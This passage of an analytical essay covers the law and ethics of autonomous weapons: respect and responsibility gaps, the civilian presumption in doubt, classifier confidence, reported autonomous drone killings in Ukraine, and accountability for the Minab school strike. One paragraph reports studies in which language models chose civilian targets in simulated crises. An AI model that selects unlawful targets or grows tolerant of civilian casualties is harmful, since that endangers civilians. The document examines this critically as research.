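Sparrow's main objection would apply even if machines made no mistakes. He argues that combatants owe their enemies respect as human beings, and that sending a machine to kill someone expresses disrespect, partly because most people understand it that way. He compares this with mutilating a corpse, which is wrong even though the victim feels nothing. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, argues that his distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. An officer who launches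 a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know whom it will kill either. Sparrow acknowledges this similarity and relies on the public's revulsion at killer robots to distinguish them from missiles, so his argument depends on attitudes that could change as people get used to the weapons. It also doesn't help a commander judge which weapon will hit fewer civilians.

### Could tireless forces make wars longer?

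The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argues that even if machines behaved better than people in some situations, a war that included them might not be better overall. People would still be fighting in it and would still commit crimes.

The number of wrongful strikes is the error rate multiplied by the number of decisions. Soldiers who make 10,000 decisions with a 6 percent error rate carry out 600 wrongful strikes. Machines with a 3 percent error rate would carry out 900 if fighting through the night and a longer war led them to make 30,000 decisions. They would carry out fewer wrongful strikes than the soldiers only if they made fewer than 20,000 decisions.

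Salinas, a US Army officer and historian who led soldiers in Afghanistan, argues that autonomous weapons could lead to more fighting. Human soldiers usually stop attacking, surrender or withdraw long before they are physically unable to go on. Without fear or exhaustion, machines would advance past their own burning wrecks until they ran out of fuel, their parts wore out or their programming stopped them, and fighting to the last machine would become normal. Salinas offers this as a warning, not a forecast, and compares it with the misplaced fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A tireless force might also defeat a human one quickly and shorten the war. The danger is probably greatest when both sides have machines and neither has a reason to stop.

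Wars might also start more easily. Sharkey argues that the sight of soldiers' coffins has restrained American governments since Vietnam, and that robots would weaken this restraint. He adds that people who say robots save lives usually mean the lives of their own soldiers. Remote-controlled drones weaken the restraint too, so this is not a reason to prefer them to autonomous weapons. But remote control still limits the size of a war, because each robot needs an operator. According to RAND, this is why Ukraine's ground robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Full autonomy would remove that limit, and some governments want it. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, as saying "We strive for full autonomy".

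Soldiers can also refuse orders. American troops learn that they don't have to follow unlawful ones, and Salinas points out that a regime whose soldiers might hesitate to fire on protesters would have no such worry about machines. Arkin wants robots to have the right to refuse unethical orders too, but a government planning a massacre would leave that ability out of its robots.

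## Can an algorithm judge a situation when the facts are in doubt?

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 does the same for objects that normally serve civilians, such as homes, schools and places of worship, when an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using them for military action. A soldier who can't tell whether a man's long bundle holds a rifle or a rake must therefore presume that the man is a civilian.

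The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the rule, and several states have tried to narrow it. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override the commander's duty to protect his own troops. France made a similar declaration. Israel and the United States never joined the treaty. Israel holds that only significant doubt counts, not a slight possibility of error. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon complained that Article 52 shifts the burden from the defender, who knows what a building is for, to the attacker. It later denied in its law of war manual that any such presumption existed. In July 2023, it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available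 information indicates they are military objectives. The revised rule is closer to the treaty but doesn't specify how strong the information has to be.

The threshold C / (B + C) falls as the target becomes more valuable, while the presumption in Article 52 stays the same. A house that might shelter a general gets the same benefit of the doubt as one that might shelter an army cook. But the rule helps only if the people reviewing a target have doubts about it. The staff who reviewed the school in Minab were reportedly confident in its military label, so they had no reason to apply the rule, even though Article 52 names schools as an example.

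To follow the rule, software would have to register doubt and count it as a reason not to attack. How hard that is depends on what the doubt is about.

### Objects, intentions and trade-offs

Software does best at classifying objects. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, argues that the duty of distinction often requires little more than classification. An enemy soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, so a weapon that recognises uniforms can identify him. As evidence that software can match people at such tasks, he cites a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, with 94.78 percent accuracy, and a detector that recognised some types of gun with nearly 95 percent certainty.

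In a reply to Heller, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) point out that the first figure comes from the company's own material. The second comes from a promotional video for a product designed to detect concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is good evidence of how well an algorithm would recognise a muddy uniform at 400 metres. Ukrainian drones now routinely use onboard software to recognise targets, but armed forces have published almost no error rates from combat.

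Inferring what someone intends is harder, though Heller thinks critics exaggerate how often the law requires it. The treaty protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and the Red Cross's commentary lists the usual signs, such as laying down arms and raising hands, or waving a white flag. An aircrew can signal surrender by waggling the plane's wings. He concludes that a machine needs to recognise only a limited number of behaviours. Fake surrenders have fooled people for centuries, so they aren't a special weakness of machines. A weapon with no life to protect could also wait longer than a soldier could to see whether a surrender is real.

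The argument is weaker for the wounded. The law also protects a soldier too badly hurt to defend himself, but he may be unconscious and give no signal, and from above he can look just like a man lying in ambush. Civilians pose a similar problem because they lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The Red Cross's examples of direct participation include firing at the enemy, which anyone can see, and delivering ammunition to the front line, which an observer can recognise only by knowing what is in the crate and where it is going.

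Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller replies that telling toy guns from real ones is a matter of object recognition, and that software might understand the mother's shouts better than a soldier who doesn't speak her language. But he concedes that if the toys look real and she shouts nothing as clear as "play" or "toy", a person would be better at understanding her fear and seeing that the children are playing.

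Schwarz and Renic cite research from 2020 and 2024 in which poor images, changing camera angles and bad weather made it hard for software to recognise what people were doing. Violence was especially hard to detect, because researchers had too little training data and harmless actions can look like violent ones. Vision models have improved since, but a sharper picture of a man digging beside a road still doesn't show what he intends to bury.

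Proportionality also requires a judgment of value. Armies already have methods for estimating civilian harm that engineers could build into a weapon. Heller accepts that machines will struggle to estimate the military advantage, because it depends on the wider battle. He also accepts that they will struggle to decide whether the harm is excessive, because there is no common unit for comparing damage to vital civilian infrastructure, for example, with the destruction of one tank and four soldiers. But he argues that people have no reliable method either. He adds that a drone that kills one fighter with three grams of explosive avoids the problem because it should harm no civilians. That is true only if the person it kills really is a fighter, so the weapon must still be able to distinguish fighters from civilians.

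Language models can discuss these trade-offs fluently, and researchers have begun to test them on the law. In *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models requests that plainly violated the law of war, and most refused. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose targets in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90, and tolerance for civilian casualties rose as the crises went on. Refusing an openly unlawful request seems easier than noticing that a target is unlawful when nobody has labelled it as such. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the rule on doubt requires more caution as the facts become less certain, and neither experiment was designed to measure whether models respond that way.

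### How software can express doubt

Most recognition software attaches a score to each label. Engineers can often calibrate these scores by checking how often the labels are correct on new test pictures. If only 80 of every 100 objects labelled as launchers with a score of 0.9 turn out to be launchers, the screen can show 0.8 instead.

The correction works only for pictures like those in the test. In snow, perhaps 60 of those 100 objects would be launchers, and the screen would still show 0.8. Scores can stay high even for objects unlike anything in the training data, because of how many classifiers calculate them. The software gives each label a raw number and then converts the numbers into shares that add up to one. With two labels, launcher and lorry, whose raw numbers are a and b,

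score for launcher = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is about 2.718. If a is 4 and b is 1, the score is 0.95. If the object looks like neither, the raw numbers might be −5 and −8, but the score is 0.95 again, because it depends only on the difference between them. A combine harvester of a kind that was never in the training pictures can therefore get the same score as a perfect view of a launcher.

To catch such cases, engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. The check can measure how far a picture is from the training data, as the skin cancer program in the British experiment on trust did, or it can compare several separately trained models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. An enemy can defeat both methods with a good inflatable launcher, which looks familiar because its makers copied a real one.

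Software that can measure its own doubt can hold fire or pass the case to a person when it is unsure. Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 objects (the figures here are invented). If it attacks everything with a confidence score above 0.7, it attacks 800 objects and is wrong about 80 of them. If it attacks only above 0.95, it attacks 300 and is wrong about six. The higher threshold prevents 74 wrongful attacks, but the army gives up 426 correct ones. If snow makes the scores unreliable, so that a fifth of the 300 are wrong, even the higher threshold leads to 60 wrongful attacks, and the army could not detect the change from the scores.

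A weapon that followed Articles 50 and 52 would need a separate "unknown" label and would have to treat anything given that label as civilian. This is simple to program, but holding fire is riskier in some situations than in others. A drone over a field can circle for a while and look again, whereas an air-defence system that does not fire on an unknown object may let a missile through. Soldiers on the ground have more ways to resolve doubt. They can call out to a man, move to where they can see his hands, or ask a villager who he is.

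### A platoon leader with no doubts

People can also fail to notice that the facts are in doubt. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong position. Two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

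He concludes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but cannot replace human judgment in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers use context and social cues to work out which, while computers only compare pixels with patterns they have learned.

His own error doesn't support this conclusion well. Ramos had elite troops, air support and several sources of information, and human judgment still failed. But a machine might have done no better, because the reports all agreed. Suppose each of the three reports was five times as likely if the enemy was there as if he wasn't. Starting from even odds, three independent reports would raise the odds to 125 to 1, or more than 99 percent. If the snipers and gunners saw what the intercepts had led them to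 expect, the three reports may have been worth little more than one, which gives odds of about 5 to 1, or 83 percent. Software that treated the reports as independent would have overestimated the chance that the enemy was there as much as a tired officer would.

Information that contradicted the reports, such as the exact position of Ramos's own men, might have stopped the attack. Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. His case therefore supports giving officers such software, but it is weak evidence for or against letting software decide alone.

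His argument about the child is independent and more convincing. A machine that only compares pixels could still outperform a soldier at many tasks, because how a system works doesn't settle how often it is right. But in this example the picture doesn't contain the answer. A soldier who has patrolled the same road for a month may know that children play there, and can also shout and see what the child does.

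The open sky and sea are less safe for autonomy than Ramos suggests, because an object that is easy to find there may still be hard to identify. The Patriot's software misclassified a British jet as a missile in 2003, and the crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter over the Strait of Hormuz.

### The ideal soldier and the ideal machine

Heller would probably regard Ramos's mistake as typical. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions, and that no such soldier exists. He changes the story of the toy guns so that the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die, and the children are 15-year-old boys. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger or fire by reflex.

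He cites experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues in which participants glimpsed men holding guns or harmless objects and had to decide quickly whether to shoot. They mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men, but race didn't affect how well they could tell a gun from a phone. In terms of the decision rule, a stereotype had lowered their threshold, so they needed less certainty before firing at a Black man. In another experiment, American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Software can apply the same threshold to everyone, although it may learn a similar prejudice if most of the armed men in its training pictures wear robes.

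Heller also borrows a hypothetical case from RAND. A commander hears that three enemy officials are travelling in a white Jeep with a black roof, finds such a Jeep and destroys it, but the people inside are civilians. He never asked how many cars in the area matched the description, and most of them did. Software could catch this mistake easily if someone had given it the traffic data.

Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. His evidence shows that people misjudge ambiguous situations, but his case that machines will do better rests largely on product claims and an expectation of progress, which they call "an article of faith". They also want the comparison to cover autonomous violence as it occurs in practice, including the people who work inside these systems. They cite an account of Maven in which a soldier could approve as many as 80 targets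 in an hour. At 45 seconds per target, even someone with excellent judgment has little chance to use it.

This is a good answer to Heller's prediction, but it doesn't rebut his point about soldiers. Critics who assume that a human would have understood the mother need evidence for that too. The most useful test would show tired soldiers and software the same ambiguous scenes, and credit them for holding fire when a scene doesn't contain enough information. The Australian experiment with trainee gunners is a partial example. The trainees' many mistakes about harmless strangers fit Heller's view of people. But the experiment tested how people used labels, not whether a machine could have produced the right ones.

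### Two attacks without an operator

In two widely reported cases, drones may have chosen whom or what to attack and killed people. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar roughly two years earlier. According to *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, from the Ukrainian news site Главком, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they attacked whatever their software recognised. Nobody could see their video or intervene. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and a truck.

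Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls this the most concrete confirmation yet of a machine killing someone on its own decision, but only "if true". There is no video of the attack. *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, from another Ukrainian site, Головне в Україні, reports that Kokhanovskyy wasn't there because a military unit ran the test. The public evidence is therefore a second-hand account from a drone maker. An inspection afterwards can find bodies, but it can't easily establish whether one of the men was already wounded or had raised his hands.

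Kokhanovskyy said everything the drones found in the area would be dead. A weapon with those instructions does not allow for the presumption of civilian status unless its software can recognise civilians and spare them. The people who drew the boundary had to be sure that it contained only lawful targets, and that had to remain true while the drones were flying. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to take part in the final stage of an attack, and the test remained a one-off. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, has described Ukrainian tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets. Those tests had caused no reported deaths by late August.

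The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer's investigation for The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators believe operators sent the drone to the petrol station and its software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks.

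It was one of about six drones flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Meduza also reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted, according to Ukrainian officials, and held pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the software had learned to attack. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna wouldn't prove much by itself, because a drone can fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates. The code is the most important evidence, but the public knows about it only from Ukrainian experts.

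The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer in their photographs was its product. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. The deaths are well established, and Russia has probably been testing drones that choose their own targets. It is less certain that this drone made the final choice itself.

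Even if it did, the three people probably didn't die because the software mistook them for something else. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks, so its recognition software may have worked as designed. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) observes that the operators selected a category of target, not a victim. An army's fuel supply can be a lawful target, but a petrol station normally serves civilians, and recognising a propane tank doesn't establish whose fuel is in it. Under Article 52, that question fell to the people who chose the petrol station before launch.

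Residents of Zaporizhzhia have started to hang plastic sheeting at an angle over gas tanks so that drones won't recognise the tanks' shape, according to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. If this works, the software will give a lower confidence score when it identifies a gas tank. Whether that protects anyone depends on how the designers programmed the drone to respond to low scores. A drone that needs a high score before it attacks might fly on, while one that attacks the best match available might dive at a fuel pump or a parked car instead.

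## Who is answerable when an algorithm's target is wrong?

Robert Sparrow, who argues that killing by machine disrespects its victims, made an earlier argument about blame in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. In his example, the aircraft hasn't malfunctioned but acts for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks who is responsible for the deaths and considers three candidates.

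The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted that risk. The machine also learns from experience, so it will do things that its programmers neither intended nor foresaw. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers, unless they were negligent, would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Armies would probably prefer to blame the officer who sent the aircraft, as they would for any other weapon. But the more freely a machine chooses its targets, the less the officer's orders determine what it does. Sparrow argues that at some point it is no longer fair to hold the officer responsible.

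Sparrow thinks the machine can't be responsible either, because only something that can be punished can be responsible, and punishment requires an ability to suffer, which the machine lacks.

His last premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He regards this as part of the minimal respect soldiers owe their enemies. If nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does, using it is wrong, however accurate it is.

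The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004, writing about learning machines in general. He argued that people hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does, and that if the machine changes its own rules while in use, nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. His version fits present systems better than Sparrow's because a vehicle detector can fail in ways that nobody predicted, even though it has no reasons of its own for classifying a lorry as a launcher.

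### Is there really nobody to blame?

One reply is that the officer answers for deciding to use the system. Suppose she knows that it picks the wrong target one time in 20 and sends it into a town anyway. She is answerable for exposing families to that risk, even though she didn't choose the family it kills. If nobody knows the error rate, she can also answer for sending an untested weapon among civilians.

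A gap in responsibility remains if the army tested the system properly, used it in the conditions it was tested for, and it still killed the wrong people for a reason nobody could have foreseen. But this looks like an accident with an ordinary weapon, such as a shell that veers off course because of a hidden flaw in the metal. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that the crucial question is then whether the weapon spreads risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could do so. Sparrow can answer that a shell doesn't select its target, a difference that matters a good deal for the aircraft he imagined but less for software that matches shapes.

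Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could close the responsibility gap by agreeing beforehand to take the blame for whatever the machine does. This would at least give somebody a reason to be careful, but agreeing to be blamed doesn't make a person guilty. When Ramos told his commander that he was responsible for the shots that wounded two Rangers, he had given the order himself, whereas a general who accepts blame in advance for a drone's mistakes has only agreed to be punished for them.

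Blame can also be shared. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armies already divide responsibility along the chain of command, and that they can do the same for autonomous weapons, with the people who built them taking a share. Sparrow considers the candidates one at a time and finds each unfit to carry the whole blame, but that doesn't rule out each carrying some of it. In practice, though, a clinic can be destroyed because an engineer, a database manager, an analyst and a commander were each slightly careless, with none of their faults serious enough to punish.

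Many wrongful deaths in war also go unpunished when people choose the targets. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged nobody with a crime, saying the crew had not known the building was a hospital. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

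Sparrow could reply that in these cases the authorities could have blamed someone and chose not to, whereas with his aircraft there is nobody to blame even if they want to. That distinction is sound, but it makes his premise hard to use against autonomous weapons alone. If a war is unjust unless someone *can* be held responsible, Kunduz meets that condition, which does nothing for the families of the dead. The larger danger of targeting software may be that it gives everyone involved a better excuse.

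### A colonel, two minutes and a clinic

In a hypothetical case, a colonel must approve or reject a strike on a building that software has labelled an ammunition store and recommended as a target. Her screen shows the label, a score of 0.93 and an estimate that no civilians will die. She approves the strike after two minutes. The building became a clinic four years ago, and the strike kills 14 people.

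An officer's criminal guilt depends mostly on her state of mind. She acts with intent if she means to attack civilians, and recklessly if she knows there is a serious risk of doing so and takes it without justification. She is negligent if she fails to notice a risk that a careful officer would have noticed.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. The statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which the court's judges have mostly taken to mean that recklessness is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a stricter view in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. It held that reckless attacks on civilians can be wilful. Human Rights Watch (2026) applies a similar standard to Minab, counting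 serious violations as war crimes if people commit them deliberately or recklessly.

| What the colonel knew | Guilty if the crime requires intent? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? | Has her state broken the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a working clinic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A warning said the record was probably out of date, and she dismissed it | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| The record's date was one click away, and she didn't look | No | Probably not | Probably |
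| The screen hid the date, and nobody had told her that records could be old | No | No | Probably, if someone else could feasibly have checked |

A military can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. The US Air Force did so after Tarnak Farm, when it found Major Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty. So the colonel who didn't click could still lose her rank or her command if her superiors wanted to pursue the case.

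Criminal law is poorly suited to errors that are unlikely in each case but almost certain overall. Suppose a colonel approves 1,000 targets and correctly believes that each is 99 percent likely to be lawful. The chance that all of them are lawful is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. She is practically certain to attack some civilians and should expect about ten wrongful strikes. Yet a court would examine one strike at a time, and for each she could truthfully say she was nearly sure the target was lawful. A prosecutor could argue that she knew civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events, which counts as intent under the Rome Statute. But the same could be said of any general who starts a long campaign, so courts would probably be reluctant to accept the argument.

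### Why software isn't a subordinate

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes others commit. The Rome Statute applies it to commanders who knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is an unusually low standard, because it lets a court convict a commander for something close to negligence.

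Targeting software doesn't count as one of the colonel's subordinates under the doctrine of command responsibility. The doctrine requires a crime by someone under her command, and software can't commit one because it has no intentions. She can't court-martial it either. The law treats it as equipment, so she answers for her own use of it and must have had whatever state of mind the crime requires. She could therefore be convicted for failing to supervise a sergeant whose murders she should have known about, but not for an equally careless failure to supervise a program that kills the same people.

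The general above her can still be liable under the doctrine. Suppose he demanded 1,000 approvals in three days and ignored reports that officers were approving targets without proper review. If the colonel was reckless, and the court accepts recklessness as enough for guilt, she has committed a crime that he should have prevented. If she was only careless, she has committed no crime, and he can be liable only if his own orders were criminal. Anything that excuses her therefore helps protect him, even if her excuse is that he gave her only two minutes.

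### What the state owes

States answer for what their armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. The rule goes back at least to the Hague Convention of 1907, which makes a state liable to pay compensation when members of its armed forces violate the laws of war. Holding the state responsible does not require finding one person who knew enough. If an analyst knew about the clinic and a colonel in another office did not, the state they both worked for still failed to take a feasible precaution.

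But a state owes reparation only if it broke a rule. If every check was reasonable and the error was unforeseeable, the attack may have been lawful, in which case the victims' families are owed nothing. To fill this gap, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even if no individual acted wilfully. She compared these weapons with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured people in ways that criminal law couldn't deal with and so encouraged the growth of tort law, the law of compensation for private wrongs. She later extended her proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks with any weapon.

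In the clinic case, her wider proposal would make the state pay in every row of the table. It would also give armies a financial reason to test software and update records. But the payments might be small relative to a military budget, and a rich state could treat them as a fee for careless bombing. Compensation also doesn't express blame. Sparrow wanted someone to take responsibility for a death, and a treasury payment might not satisfy him or the families.

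States sometimes pay without admitting fault. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. Iran would find it harder to bring a similar case over Minab, because one of the treaties it relied on in that case ended in 2019.

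### What must the colonel know to deserve blame?

People usually deserve blame for a result only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were risking. To understand the risk, the colonel needs to know the software's error rate for targets like this one and the age of the evidence, which she would also need to know to trust the software. She has control only if she has time to check and can refuse without ruining her career.

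She can still deserve blame if it is her own fault that she doesn't know this. An officer who skipped the training session on old records can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know about them. She might also be at fault for taking the job or staying in it. If she knew on Monday that two minutes were too few but kept approving targets until Friday, she is partly to blame for Friday's strike because she didn't complain. It would be harsh to put much blame on a junior officer whose complaints nobody would have heard, and easier to justify blaming a colonel who could have reached a general.

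If she had neither the knowledge nor the time, her approval is a formality, and she may become a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

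The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that, even without AI, an organisation can blame a few individuals for a wrong target. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six other employees. They may well have been careless, but every stage of the review had failed to notice that the location was wrong.

Designers are better protected. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed *Koohi v. United States*, a lawsuit by families of passengers on the Iranian airliner against the government and the makers of the Vincennes's combat system. The court held that neither owed a duty of care to people at whom the military directs force in combat, even by mistake. A company that sells targeting software to the Pentagon could probably rely on the same reasoning. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, and the agency that keeps the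 old database didn't approve the strike on Minab. Each of these positions may be correct in law, but together they shift the blame towards whoever launched the strike.

Poor software doesn't excuse every approver who works with it, since an officer who can't tell what is in a building can usually decline to bomb it. It seems fairest to blame people according to their power to prevent the error. The colonel answers for ignoring a warning, the database's owners for leaving the record uncorrected, the designers for a screen that hides the record's date, and the general for the pace of the work. Present law can punish the colonel much more easily than the others.

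### The UN mission's findings on Minab

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022, chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain. On 17 September 2026 the mission published its findings on the strike on a school in Minab. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab strike, where it counted 22 dead. Centcom denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

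Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the attackers had aimed at the school building. They ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the naval base next door, and found no sign of military use of the school. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* adds that, by the mission's account, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Earlier reports described only an old database label. Both accounts may be true, but a search for a particular man would have given someone a new reason to look closely at the site.

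The mission's most important finding is, in effect, that the attackers were reckless. It wrote that the failure to update the record and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", and that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* goes further and says the mission found an intent to strike a civilian target. The passages it quotes establish only that someone meant to hit the building, not that they knew it was a school.

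The mission based its finding of recklessness partly on what American leaders had said in public. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* cites Hegseth's promise early in the war to do away with "stupid rules of engagement". Such remarks are good evidence of a general attitude and may explain why commanders hurried, but they are weak evidence of what anyone knew about one building in Minab.

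Lawyers have criticised the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) objects to the analysis even though its author regards the whole American and Israeli attack as an act of aggression and has no doubt that both countries committed war crimes during it. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

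A charge of launching an indiscriminate attack faces two difficulties. Such an attack is usually one that isn't aimed at a specific military objective, or that uses a weapon that can't be aimed at one. That description suits Lamerd, where the mission says the missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a residential area. At Minab, however, precise missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and a defence lawyer would argue that the attackers honestly believed it was a base. The charge therefore depends heavily on proving recklessness. The mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", but a state can't stand trial for a war crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that a particular commander was aware of the risk. CNN's report that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence would, if true, be the obvious place to start.

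*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. In response to the published findings, White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict and that the Human Rights Council had spent decades "spouting unserious nonsense". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither statement disputes a particular fact about the school. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, which may well be right but doesn't answer an accusation of recklessness.

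### Has anyone been held to account?

The UN report isn't legally binding, though prosecutors could use its evidence. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC, and the United States can veto any Security Council referral to the court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but that would also expose its own officials to prosecution, and the same mission accuses them of crimes against humanity for killing protesters.

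That leaves the American military to investigate itself. By late November 2026 no charges, dismissals or disciplinary action over Minab had been publicly announced, though the military may have reprimanded people privately. The Russian news site 72news, relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported on 22 November that the Pentagon still hadn't stated the causes of the strike. It also reported that Hegseth had ordered in March that congressional delegations to Centcom's region get no help without his personal approval, and that the Pentagon had refused to let Senator Chris Murphy visit the base in Qatar that houses Centcom's regional headquarters.

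Members of Congress from both chambers want to force the Pentagon to hand over its Minab report. According to The Straits Times, a provision in the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the committee within 30 days of completing the investigation. Officials said in October that the work had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing, and the 30 days would not begin as long as it says so.

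## Under what conditions could lethal force be delegated?

Armies rarely punish anyone for a wrongful strike, so civilians depend heavily on the rules a weapon must meet before deployment. The United States has such rules for autonomous weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed stricter ones for a treaty. The two sets of rules agree on more than the public debate over "killer robots" suggests, but they differ on whether a machine may ever select a person as its target.

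### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each attack, because an officer can also exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where a weapon may search for targets, for how long and of what kind. According to Tan, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording is deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the rewrite missed an opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

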